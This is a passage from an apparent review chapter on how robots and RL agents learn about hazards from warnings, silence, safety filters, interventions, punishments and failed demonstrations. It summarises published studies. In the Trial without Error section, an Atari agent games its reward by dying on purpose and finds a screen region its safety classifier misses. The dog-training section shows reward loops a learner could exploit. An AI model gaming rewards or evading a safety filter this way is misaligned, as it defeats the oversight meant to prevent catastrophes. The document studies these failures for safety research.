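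### What people infer from an omission

People also treat silence as evidence and consider the reason for it. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) studied this in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, using a toy's functions instead of hazards, but the inference is the same. A helpful teacher who knew of other functions would probably have shown them.

In one experiment, 85 preschoolers played with a toy made of coloured pipes. It could squeak, light up, play notes and show a child their reflection. For one group, an adult said she would show how the toy worked and made it squeak. A second group got the same lesson, but the adult then remembered something she had to do and left at once. For a third group, she made the toy squeak as if by accident, and she showed a fourth group none of the toy's functions. Every child then played alone for as long as they liked.

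| What the adult did | Play time | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught the squeak, then broke off | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Found the squeak "by accident" | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Only showed the toy | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

The first group differed significantly from the other three combined on every measure, although its play time was close to that of the third group. The second group is the most informative comparison because these children had the same lesson and the same friendly attention as the first group. The interruption lowered the hit rate. A teacher who has to leave might have had more to show, so her silence about other functions was weak evidence that there were none.

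A second experiment with 64 children varied who received the lesson. Children who were taught directly found an average of 0.50 other functions, and those who overheard the adult teaching another child found 0.75. Those who overheard her teaching their own parent found 1.31, and those who heard her say that she liked making the toy squeak found 1.00. Bonawitz and colleagues argue that a teacher may leave out things that an adult pupil already knows or wouldn't care about, so a child can infer little from the omission. The children learned to work the squeaker equally well when the pupil was a parent, which suggests that they weren't paying less attention. Similarly, a robot should infer little if nobody warns the gardener about wet cement, since the gardener may have laid it.

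*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* repeated part of this work with 148 preschoolers. Children who saw an adult demonstrate a function as a lesson tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with about 6 in the other three experimental groups. They also found fewer functions, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the difference wasn't significant once the researchers had corrected for running two tests.

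Children can revise their opinion of a teacher's thoroughness. *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014) found that six- and seven-year-olds rated teachers lower if a toy they demonstrated had functions they hadn't shown. Six-year-olds also explored a toy more broadly when its demonstrator had left something out before.

A robot can do the same with warnings. Suppose it thinks that the teacher's hit rate is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3. An unwarned tile then has a 9.5% chance of being a hazard. If the robot discovers one hazard that the teacher didn't mention, the lower hit rate becomes seven times as likely as the higher one, and the chance that the next unwarned tile is a hazard rises to 14%. However, the robot may have to step on a hazard to discover it, whereas a child who finds an extra function gets to play some music.

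### Which tile, which colour, which action

A warning can also fail to identify the hazard. If the teacher shouts "no!" as the robot steps onto an orange tile from the north, the hazard could be that tile, all orange tiles, or entering from the north. The agents in EPO-Safe faced this problem when they had to infer rules about directions from one-bit danger signals.

Later silence can help settle how broadly a warning applies. Suppose the robot thinks "this tile only" and "all orange tiles" are equally likely, then crosses a second orange tile and hears nothing. If the teacher's hit rate is 0.9, the probability that all orange tiles are dangerous falls from 50% to about 10%. If the hit rate is 0.3, it falls only to 42%. A robot that overestimates its teacher's hit rate will therefore also read warnings too narrowly.

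A teacher can use words to narrow a warning's scope in advance, but much depends on the wording. Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, built a system that turns spoken warnings into no-go zones for a mobile robot. An AI model finds the object in the robot's camera image and draws a box around it, and the system projects that box onto the floor plan. In a simulated living room with a workout corner, the command to avoid the "floormat and weights" produced a zone 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which took up most of the room.

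The first zone is a little too small to be safe, and the second might keep the robot from doing its job. The system only adds zones, so the robot can't shrink one that turns out to be too large. When the person gives no command, the system adds no zone, so it treats floor as safe if nobody has mentioned it and the sensors detect no obstacle there. This amounts to assuming a hit rate of 1.

Tabbara and colleagues tested whether a robot applies a warning to the right object. They trained a *safety filter*, a program that checks each action a robot is about to take and replaces it if it seems unsafe. Theirs takes the warning as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". They then placed two objects in front of a simulated arm, named one in the warning, and steered the arm towards each in turn. In a task that involved moving a block, the arm touched the named object 26% of the time and the unnamed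 one 74% of the time, so the filter wasn't just avoiding both objects. With objects that weren't in the training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so the filter barely distinguished the named object from the other one.

A warning's scope is harder to determine when a robot keeps the warning for later use. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (2026) notes that a robot with a growing collection of safety rules has to work out which ones apply to its current task and surroundings. A rule about keeping liquids away from electronics matters when the robot carries a full cup past a laptop, but probably shouldn't stop it from putting an empty cup on the same desk.

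### How bad the hazard is

Even a warning with a clear scope usually conveys only the sign of the reward, not its size. Suppose a robot loses 3 points by going round a tile. It should cross the tile if the penalty for stepping on it is 2 points, but go round if the penalty is 10. A person could reasonably say "Don't step there" in either case, because they may not know how long the detour is.

The harm from misjudging the teacher also depends on the size of the penalty. After silence, the robot should compare the 3 points for the detour with the penalty times the probability of a hazard. A robot that puts this probability at 2.6% will cross unless the penalty is more than about 117. If the probability is really 15.6%, it should go round whenever the penalty is more than about 19. So for penalties between 19 and 117, a robot that overrates the teacher will cross when it should go round.

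A warning can be evidence of a penalty's size if teachers are more likely to mention serious hazards. If a teacher warns about 90% of the tiles with a penalty of 10 but only 30% of those with a penalty of 2, and the two kinds are equally common, a warning raises the probability of the larger penalty from 50% to 75%. The robot can infer this only if it knows how the teacher's chance of giving a warning depends on the penalty.

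A designer can avoid estimating the size of a penalty by treating a warning as a *hard constraint*, which means the robot never takes the action, whatever it would gain. With an ordinary penalty, the robot can weigh the danger against the detour. If the detour loses 3 points, the constraint wastes 1 point on each tile whose penalty is really 2. But a robot that assumes a penalty of 2 will cross the tile, which loses 7 points more than the detour if the true penalty is 10, and 997 more if it is 1,000. So constraints are attractive when some hazards could be very bad and there is usually a way round.

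Hard constraints are less attractive when the teacher has warned the robot about every route to the goal. A robot with hard constraints then has to stay where it is, while one with penalties can take the least dangerous route. False alarms also have a lasting effect under hard constraints, because a robot that never enters a warned tile can't find out for itself that the tile is safe. Even with the vigilant teacher, 18% of the warned tiles are safe.

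A constraint also has to cover more than the hazard itself, because a robot driving towards a coffee spill may be going too fast to stop. Santos and colleagues and Tabbara and colleagues both deal with this by *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory. Let $m(s)$ be the distance between the robot and the forbidden area, counted as negative once the robot is inside. If $s'$ is the state that follows when the robot takes action $a$, the value of a state is

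$$V(s) = \min\big\{\,m(s),\ \max_a V(s')\,\big\}.$$

This resembles the equation for Q-values, but it takes the smallest margin along the way instead of adding up rewards, so nothing the robot gains later can make up for a moment inside the forbidden area. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the spill and needs 1.5 metres to brake, with no room to turn. Its current margin is 1, but at best it can stop half a metre inside the spill, so $V$ is −0.5. The filter should take over while $V$ is still positive.

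This method guarantees safety when the forbidden area and the way the robot moves are known exactly. The filter that Tabbara and colleagues trained has to estimate $V$ from camera images and a sentence, so it can't guarantee that the robot will obey the sentence, even though the sentence is meant as an absolute rule. In the block task, the unfiltered robot always succeeded but hit an object it should have avoided in 76% of runs. With the filter, collisions fell to 46% and success to 40%. In a table-wiping task, the filter cut collisions only from 84% to 72%, while the share of dirt wiped up fell from 62% to 6%.

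### Sorting warnings from advice

People who explain a task in their own words mix warnings with advice, background and reasons. For *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked five people to explain how to play a Mario video game. They sorted the sentences using *sentiment analysis*, which judges whether a text is positive or negative. They treated positive and neutral sentences as advice about what to do, and negative ones as warnings about what to avoid.

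At first, the program correctly sorted only 56% of free explanations into advice and warnings. For example, it took "If you see a shell shooting at you, jump to avoid it" for a warning, although the participant meant it as advice. Krening and colleagues think such mistakes happen partly because people add reasons and consequences to their advice. They then split each negative sentence into clauses and counted the sentence as advice if at least half of its clauses were positive or neutral. Accuracy rose to 83% on free explanations and from 50% to 86% on explanations that followed a prompt.

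The second figure is less impressive than it looks. The prompt had asked for advice, and only 4 of the 44 sentences were warnings, so a program that labelled everything as advice would have been right 91% of the time. Some mistakes also matter more than others, because if the program takes the warning "do not walk right into an enemy" for advice, Mario starts out by walking into enemies.

The learner used the sorted sentences to set starting values. For each object, actions that people had advised started at +2,000, those they had warned against at −2,000, and all others at 0. The learner added up the values over all the objects in view. After following this guidance a set number of times, it relied on its own experience.

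In one example of the problem of size, Mario sees a coin and an enemy. The teacher has advised moving right when there is a coin and warned against moving left. When there is an enemy, the teacher has advised jumping right and warned against walking right.

| Action | Starting value | Value after experience |
|---|---|---|
| Jump right | 2,000 | 60 |
| Walk right | 0 | −40 |
| Move left | −2,000 | −1 |

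The two warnings start out with equal weight, so moving left looks like the worst choice. The learner finds out from experience that moving left only misses a coin, while walking right injures Mario. It can learn this way because Mario can be hurt hundreds of times, which would not be acceptable for a cook handling raw chicken.

Adding warnings to advice roughly doubled the learner's reward. The warnings may not be the only cause, because the version with warnings also considered all the visible objects together. *Object-Focused Advice in Reinforcement Learning*, a shorter 2016 paper by the same group, reports that after 400 rounds Mario fell into 16% of chasms with the best participant's advice and 34% without any advice.

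Chasms also show how unreliable silence can be. They killed Mario more often than anything else, yet none of the five people gave any advice about them when explaining the game freely. Three did when the researchers asked for one action per object, and all five did when they filled in a survey that listed the objects. Five people are too few to estimate these rates precisely, but a learner that took their first explanations as complete would have had no warning about chasms. People also left out the steps in the landscape, which Krening and colleagues thought were too obvious to mention.

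### Instructions and descriptions

To keep a learner away from poisonous mushrooms, a teacher can say "take that one" or "blue ones are bad". In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) call the first an *instruction*, which tells the learner what to do, and the second a *description*, which tells it something about the reward function. They argue that the better choice depends on how long the learner will be on its own.

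In their model, a learner visits patches with three kinds of mushroom each and picks one per patch. The teacher sees only the first patch and speaks once. If the learner will visit $H$ patches in all, the value of an utterance $u$ is

$$U(u) = \frac1H\,U_{\text{present}}(u) + \Big(1 - \frac1H\Big)\,U_{\text{future}}(u).$$

The first term is the learner's expected reward in the patch the teacher sees, and the second is the average over all possible patches. The number $H$, which the paper calls the *horizon*, measures the learner's autonomy.

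There are nine kinds of mushroom, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Green adds 2 points, blue subtracts 2 and red adds 0. Spots add 1 point, stripes subtract 1 and a plain cap adds 0. Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a plain blue one (−2).

A learner told to "take the spotted red one" earns 1 point in the current patch. In future patches, the instruction helps only when there is a spotted red mushroom, which is a third of the time. Otherwise the learner picks at random, so its future average is 0.25. If the teacher instead warns that blue is bad, the learner picks at random between the two red mushrooms in the current patch and earns 0 on average. But the warning helps in almost all other patches, so the learner's future average is about 0.96.

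| Patches the learner will visit | Instruction | Warning about blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Very many | 0.25 | 0.96 |

In this example, the warning becomes the better choice from the third patch on. Simulations over all 84 possible first patches showed the same general pattern, with instructions working better for short horizons and descriptions for long ones.

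People's choices followed the model fairly well. The researchers asked 99 people to act as guides for 28 tourists each. Each tourist would visit the patch in view and then zero, one or three others. Guides mostly gave instructions to tourists who would visit only that patch and descriptions to the rest, and 96 of the 99 used both.

A learner can use this pattern to work out how broadly to apply what it hears. "Take the spotted red one" suggests a teacher thinking about this patch, while "spotted ones are good" suggests one thinking further ahead. Sumers and colleagues built a pragmatic learner that infers the horizon and the reward function together. After one utterance from a human guide, it could expect 0.94 points per future patch, versus 0.79 for a learner that took the words literally. Two learners that assumed the same horizon for every guide scored 0.83 and 0.91. The pragmatic learner's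 advantage over the literal one is somewhat reassuring, because pragmatic learning did no better than literal learning with Milli and Dragan's human demonstrators. However, the guides chose from drop-down menus with 25 options, so the learner had much less to misunderstand than in ordinary speech.

The learners also used what they had heard as a starting point for trial and error. Over 25 choices, a learner without guidance fell 12.1 points short of the best possible total. One that took the utterance literally fell 10.2 short, and the pragmatic learner that inferred the horizon fell 9.6 short.

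In the model, the teacher cares only about what the learner will do, so it has a reason to exaggerate. Calling spotted mushrooms worth 2 points instead of 1 makes the learner more likely to pick them. But the guides regularly chose the true description even when the exaggerated one would have earned more. A learner that could count on such honesty could take a stated number at face value and learn how bad a hazard is, which it can't learn from a bare "don't". However, the guides were recommending imaginary mushrooms, and people who warn about real dangers may be more tempted to exaggerate.

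Unlike demonstrations, descriptions can also cover things that aren't present. A guide can describe a deadly mushroom that doesn't grow in this wood, but this only helps if the guide thinks of it.

### Hazards that nobody thought of

An engineer's reward function is also a kind of description, and it can leave things out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, so she gives no penalty for lava. If the robot takes her reward function literally, it will drive through lava whenever that is the shortest way.

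Their proposal is to treat the written reward function, which they call the *proxy*, as evidence about what Alice wants in the situations she had in mind. They assume that she is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that it leads to good behaviour there. If $w^*$ lists the true weights on dirt, grass, lava and the target, and $\tilde w$ lists the weights she wrote, then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big\{\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\big\}.$$

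Here $\tilde\phi$ is the amount of each terrain a robot following the proxy would encounter on Alice's training map, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at choosing proxies. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to get a probability for each possible $w^*$.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever reward function Alice writes. The formula multiplies the true weight on lava by this zero, so the weight has no effect on the result. If the robot initially considered −10, 0 and 10 equally likely values for the weight, it still does after reading her reward function. The weights on grass and dirt affect what happens on the training map, so the robot learns something about those. In terms of the earlier model, Alice's hit rate for lava is zero, so her silence about it leaves the prior unchanged.

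Being unsure isn't enough to keep the robot safe. A robot that maximises its average reward will use the average lava weight, which is zero in this example, and drive straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it prepare for the worst. It draws a set of possible weights from its beliefs and picks the route $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi).$$

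Suppose the target is worth 10 points, the direct route crosses one lava tile, and taking the detour loses 3 points. The direct route scores 0 in the worst case and the detour always scores 7, so the robot takes the detour.

Which case is worst depends on what counts as zero. If the robot gives standing still a value of zero under every set of weights, it will stay put unless it finds a route that beats standing still under all of them. The researchers tried several reference points, and the robot's average experience on the training map worked best. They also found it safer to take the worst case separately at each step, because taking it for the whole route at once requires one sampled set of weights that happens to be pessimistic about every kind of terrain. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists the same options for planning cautiously and describes their aim as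 avoiding actions whose reward varies a lot across the possible weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot that reasoned about Alice's intentions entered the lava much less often than the one that took the proxy literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about all the terrain in training, but in testing one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The literal robot could therefore head for the lava. The robot that reasoned about Alice's intentions couldn't tell which sensor her reward depended on, so it went to a place that both sensors read as the target.

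In the hardest version, the robot had no feature for lava, only 50 numbers describing each tile. If Alice's proxy was a weighted sum of these raw numbers, the method still worked about as well as before. If the proxy depended on a program that first classified each tile as dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse. The literal robot did worse because the program was fairly likely to label at least one lava tile as the target. The cautious robot's inference was harder because it had to use a weighted sum of the raw numbers to explain behaviour planned on the classified terrain.

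Caution can also make the robot miss rewards. It avoids lava because it has no information about what lava is worth, so it will also avoid anything else Alice left out. If the unfamiliar tile in the example held a pot of gold worth 10 points, the direct route would be worth 20, but the robot would still take the detour and get 7. In a world where most new things are harmless, it would spend much of its time on unnecessary detours.

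The method also requires the robot to know which situations Alice had in mind. If it wrongly believes that her training map contained lava, it will take the missing penalty as a sign that lava is fine. A learner that overestimates a teacher's vigilance makes a similar mistake when it assumes a tile is safe because the teacher didn't warn about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be the key to a better solution. A robot that finds a strange tile could ask Alice about it before choosing a route, and the five Mario players suggest that people are far better at warning about a danger when somebody names it. But the robot can only ask about what it recognises as new. If it saw only a classifier's labels, and the classifier labelled lava as the target, it would have nothing to ask about.

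## Learning about hazards from interventions, punishments and failures

A teacher who watches the learner doesn't have to think of every hazard in advance. If Alice sees her robot driving towards lava, she can take over the controls, even if she never thought of lava when she wrote the reward function. She can also punish the robot afterwards, or show it a recording of another robot that drove into lava. The robot then has to learn about the hazard from what she did.

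### Taking the wheel

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) developed a method for a car that drives itself while an expert watches. When the car is about to go wrong, the expert takes over, steers it back to safety and returns control. The car learns both from these takeovers and from the times when the expert does nothing.

The learner has a value function $C(s,a)$ that scores how bad each action is in each state, and the car always takes the action with the lowest score. Each moment of driving adds a constraint on these scores:

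- While the expert leaves the car alone, its actions are good enough, so $C(s,a) \le 0$.
- Just before a takeover, its actions are bad, so $C(s,a) > 0$.
- While the expert drives, the expert's action $a$ is better than every alternative $a'$, so $C(s,a) < C(s,a')$.

The learner adjusts the scores to reduce the total amount by which they break these constraints. An action that the expert let pass adds 0.4 to the total if its score is 0.4, and nothing if its score is −0.4. After each short drive, the learner adds the new constraints to all the old ones and fits the scores again.

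The expert can't react instantly, so the learner has to decide how much of the driving before a takeover to count as bad. Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 steps, or about 3 metres, because the car plans that far ahead and has usually made its mistake by then.

They tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to turn a sharp corner. The table compares the method with a learner that copied complete demonstrations and one that learned only from what the expert did during takeovers. Jerkiness, measured after training, is how abruptly the steering changed. The human driver scored 0.0114.

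| What the car learned from | Expert's samples before it stopped crashing | All samples | Jerkiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete demonstrations | Still crashing after 1,680 | 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Takeovers only | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Takeovers and the time between them | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |

The 311 samples are about one minute of expert control, although the expert had to watch for nearly four times as long. The car that learned only from takeovers needed fewer samples but weaved along the corridor, because most of its data showed an expert swerving away from walls. A learner trained on such data can become very good at recovering from dangerous positions without learning how to avoid them.

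The task was also easier than "from scratch" suggests, because the car had a map and only five weights to learn. Its score was a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

The method treats every moment without a takeover as approval, so it depends on a consistent expert. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), an extended account of the work, describes a simulated race in which the expert was a neural network that often scored similar-looking situations very differently. The learner improved quickly at first but then stopped improving. In another simulation, the researchers varied how readily the expert stepped in. An expert who intervened too early kept the learner from making instructive mistakes, and one who intervened too late gave it almost nothing to learn from.

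In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained mobile robots in real time from interventions and demonstrations. Their method, PVP4Real, needs no reward function or pretraining.

### Blocking an action before it happens

An expert who takes over late may still let the learner do some damage. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without making a single catastrophic mistake. A person sees each action before the agent carries it out. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. These decisions are used to train a *Blocker*, a classifier that recognises catastrophic actions. Once the Blocker is accurate enough, it takes over from the person and stays in place permanently.

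A missed catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm, so Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to stop anything even slightly suspicious. If this kept the agent from learning the game, they could gradually relax the setting.

The researchers tested the scheme on three Atari games and chose a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. Two of the researchers watched the agents for about four and a half hours per game. Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well.

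In Road Runner, the scheme cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate deaths. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had apparently not learned to recognise danger in that part of the screen. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

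The classifier faces a harder test than most warning systems. An agent that gains from a catastrophe will keep trying actions until it finds one that the classifier misses, so a high hit rate on past data does little to guarantee that the classifier will catch new catastrophes.

The scheme also takes a great deal of human time. The total is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations for each catastrophe and by the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs to see. For Pong, this was

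$$0.8 \text{ seconds} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

The middle number was small because the agent often attempted catastrophes at first. Once it had learned to avoid them, it attempted only about one per 100,000 observations. If it had behaved that well from the start, the Blocker would have needed 110 days of labelling to see the same 120 examples. Warnings therefore take longer to collect when the agent is careful. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a game with many rooms and ledges, Montezuma's Revenge, would take a person at least a year. They also chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment, which isn't possible when the fatal mistake happens long before the accident.

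The safety filters in the previous section are a more recent version of the same idea. With these filters, a person can name a new hazard in a sentence instead of labelling thousands of frames.

Saunders and colleagues tested whether a large penalty could replace blocking by letting agents carry out catastrophic actions and then penalising them. In Pong and Road Runner, the catastrophes never stopped, even though the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned about the penalty. As it got better at avoiding the bottom of the screen, it was penalised less often, and further training overwrote the earlier learning. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3.

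### Punishment as a message

The penalty in Pong was a number for the agent to avoid, but people often mean something different when they punish. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two kinds of learner. A *reward-maximising* learner tries to get biscuits and avoid scoldings. An *action-signalling* learner treats them as evidence of whether it did the right thing.

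Suppose a dog lives on a grid of nine tiles. It starts in the lower left corner, and its owner wants it to walk up the left side and along the top to the house in the upper right corner. The other four tiles are flower beds. The owner gives 1 point for each correct move and takes away 1 point for each wrong one.

Going straight to the house takes four moves and earns 4 points. The dog could instead go up twice and right once, earning 3 points, then down through the flower beds, losing 2, and left onto the path again, earning 1. This brings it back to the start with 2 points, ready to repeat the loop. With a discount factor of 0.99, circling for ever is worth about 34 points, compared with 3.9 for going to the house. A reward-maximising dog would therefore never go home, whereas an action-signalling dog would learn the right route from the same feedback.

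An owner can remove such loops by rewarding only arrival at the house, or by deducting for each step back what the dog earned for the step forward. Potential shaping follows the second rule, so it never changes the best policy.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched virtual dogs make every possible move on this grid. They responded to each move on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (1). The loop through the flower beds earned an average of 1.20 points per lap. Of the 39 people, 36 created at least one loop that a reward-maximising dog would gain from repeating. The loops were often rewarding even by these people's own account of what a dog would like, since 35 of them said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. An earlier report of this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*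 (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), found only one person whose feedback fitted a reward-maximising dog.

A group of 16 people rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, rather than marking single moves as right or wrong. Perhaps they wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first. A reward-maximising dog could exploit this even more easily, by walking back and forth.

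The type of punishment made little difference. Among 80 more people, 36 of the 40 who used a scale with only physical responses created such loops, as did 35 of the 40 who used one with only spoken responses.

The later experiments make another explanation of these results less likely, namely that people want to provide incentives but don't foresee the loops. People trained a single dog that seemed to improve from day to day, although its moves were fixed in advance. After two perfect days, the dog walked round the loop in front of them, and they still gave it 0.67 points on average. After seven perfect days, the average no longer differed significantly from zero, so people do cut back eventually, but they went on rewarding the correct steps. In a third set of experiments, people trained programs that did respond to feedback, including some that maximised reward. Ho and colleagues again found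 a strong bias towards using feedback as a message.

In *Punishment*, a related study of people who punish each other, participants expected punishments that conveyed a message but imposed no cost to work as well as those that imposed one.

For a learner, the practical lesson is to treat a punishment as evidence about what the teacher wants. Ho and colleagues' action-signalling learner does this with Bayes' rule. If $\pi^*$ is a policy that the teacher might be trying to teach, and $f_i$ is the feedback on action $a_i$ in state $s_i$, then

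$$P(\pi^* \mid \text{history}) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*).$$

This calculation is the same as for a spoken warning and has the same weakness, because the learner needs to know how often the teacher punishes harmless actions. The strength of a punishment may also be a poor guide to how bad the hazard is. As the dog improved, people praised it less for the same correct step.

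### Reading prohibitions from a detour

When an expert never makes a mistake, the demonstrations contain no punished or blocked actions, but the learner may still notice that the expert passes up an obvious shortcut. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2020) assume that the learner already knows the ordinary reward, such as 1 point lost per step, and has to find out which states or actions are forbidden.

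They use the maximum-entropy model of the expert, but give forbidden routes a probability of zero. If $C$ is the set of prohibitions and $\xi$ is a route that respects them, then

$$P(\xi \mid C) = \frac{\exp\{R(\xi)\}}{Z(C)},$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $\exp\{R\}$ over all the routes that are still allowed.

In a small example grid, walls leave three routes to the goal. The first takes two steps and crosses an orange tile, the second takes four steps and crosses a purple tile, and the third takes four steps on white tiles. The expert takes the white route. If nothing is forbidden, the short route is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as either of the others, because each extra step loses a point. The white route then has a probability of $1/(7.4+1+1)$, or about 11%. The learner checks how each possible prohibition would change that probability.

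| Forbidden tiles | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| Purple | 12% |
| Orange | 50% |
| Orange and purple | 100% |

Forbidding orange makes the expert's choice much less surprising, so the learner adds that prohibition first. At each step, the algorithm adds the one prohibition that removes the most probability from routes the expert didn't take, without ruling out any route the expert did take.

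The learner also needs a rule for when to stop adding prohibitions. Forbidding purple as well would double the probability of the expert's route, but the expert might have picked one of two equally good routes. This is the same weak evidence as a single walk on the pavement. Without a stopping rule, the learner would forbid every tile that the expert could have used but didn't. Scobee and Sastry stop when a further prohibition would improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour by less than a set amount. Setting that amount too high makes the learner miss real hazards, and setting it too low makes it add false prohibitions.

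They tested the method in a simulated grid and on recordings of people walking around an obstacle. The method assumes that the expert never breaks a prohibition, so if the expert carelessly stepped onto the orange tile even once, the method would permanently treat that tile as allowed.

A forbidden tile can look just like one that carries a large penalty. If crossing orange carried a 3-point penalty, the expert would still cross it on about one walk in six, and the learner would soon find out that it was allowed. With a 10-point penalty, the expert would cross it only about once in 6,000 walks, so nobody could tell the penalty from a prohibition after a few dozen demonstrations.

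A longer detour would help distinguish a penalty from a prohibition. If the other two routes were 14 steps longer than the short cut instead of 2, an expert who lost 10 points on orange would cross it 96% of the time, while an expert who obeyed a prohibition never would. But a penalty of 1,000 would still look like a prohibition. As with the hard constraints in the previous section, the difference matters most when every route to the goal crosses orange.

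The expert might also avoid a tile because it is impossible to enter. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Learning of Environment Dynamics for Sequential Tasks*, designed a learner that uses a teacher's detours to infer how its environment works. In one simulated grid, a wall with a single doorway separated the starting area from four possible goals. The demonstrations never touched the wall, but the learner worked out where the doorway was and used that knowledge for all four goals. A comparison learner that explained the detours only by separate penalties for each task had to learn to use the doorway separately for each goal.

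This inference is useful when there are several tasks, because the wall stays in place when the goal changes. Even several tasks don't let the robot fully distinguish a wall from a hazard, since the teacher would also go around lava on every task. Confusing the two makes no difference to the next walk, but a robot that mistook lava for a wall might not recognise the danger of being pushed towards it.

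### Learning from what went wrong

Good demonstrations contain little information about hazards that the expert never goes near. Failed demonstrations can provide this information, and people produce plenty of them while learning a task. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) give the learner a set of successful demonstrations and a set of failed ones. The learner looks for a reward under which its behaviour has the same feature counts as the successes but different feature counts from the failures.

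A failed walk usually contains many harmless steps, so the learner has to avoid blaming all of them. Shiarlis and colleagues give each feature an ordinary weight, which serves to match the successes, and an extra weight

$$v = \frac{\mu^{\text{learner}} - \mu^{\text{failed}}}{\lambda},$$

where $\mu$ is the feature count and $\lambda$ limits the influence of the failures. Suppose that the failed walks cross three white tiles and one purple one, while the learner's own walks cross three white tiles and no purple ones. White then gets an extra weight of zero and purple gets $-1/\lambda$. If the failed walks also happened to pass a bench, the learner would blame the bench as well, unless some of the successes passed it too.

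In experiments with simulated tasks and data from a real robot, this method learned faster and generalised better than IRL from successes alone. The advantage was greatest when there were few successful demonstrations.

Venuto, Boussioux and colleagues (2019), in *Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning*, use only bad demonstrations. Their agent already has a reward for reaching a goal, and it watches a demonstrator that heads for danger. It sees where the demonstrator goes but not its actions or aims. The agent then maximises

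$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(d_{\text{agent}} \,\Vert\, d_{\text{demo}}\big).$$

The first term is the agent's ordinary reward. The second, weighted by $\beta$, measures how much the places the agent visits differ from those the demonstrator visits. When the agent has only camera images, a neural network estimates how familiar each image would be to the demonstrator, and the agent gets a larger bonus for less familiar ones. For an image estimated to be as familiar as one seen 100 times, the agent gets a tenth of the bonus it would get for one seen once.

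Venuto and colleagues trained demonstrators to walk into lava in small gridworlds. Agents that learned to avoid the demonstrators' behavior found the goal somewhat sooner and ended up staying one tile further from the lava. The researchers had expected only modest gains in speed because these grids are easy to solve anyway.

This approach works best when the demonstrator does nothing but seek danger. If the demonstrator had to pass through a doorway to reach the lava, using the same doorway would reduce the agent's bonus, even if the goal was also on the other side. Similarly, a novice cook who tried to be as different as possible from a reckless one would stop chopping vegetables as well as using a dirty knife. The agent also gets a bonus for going where the demonstrator never went, whether or not those places are safe.

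Mistakes can also help people learn what a robot will do. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* describes an experiment in which 39 people learned how two simulated robots behave. One was a taxi that had to collect and deliver a package, losing points for each step and for driving through mud. After some correct demonstrations, one group had to predict the robot's route in a new grid. A second group also explained its prediction. A third group first saw a wrong route and had to explain and correct the mistake. The wrong routes were based on common errors by earlier participants, such as driving through mud because they underestimated its penalty.

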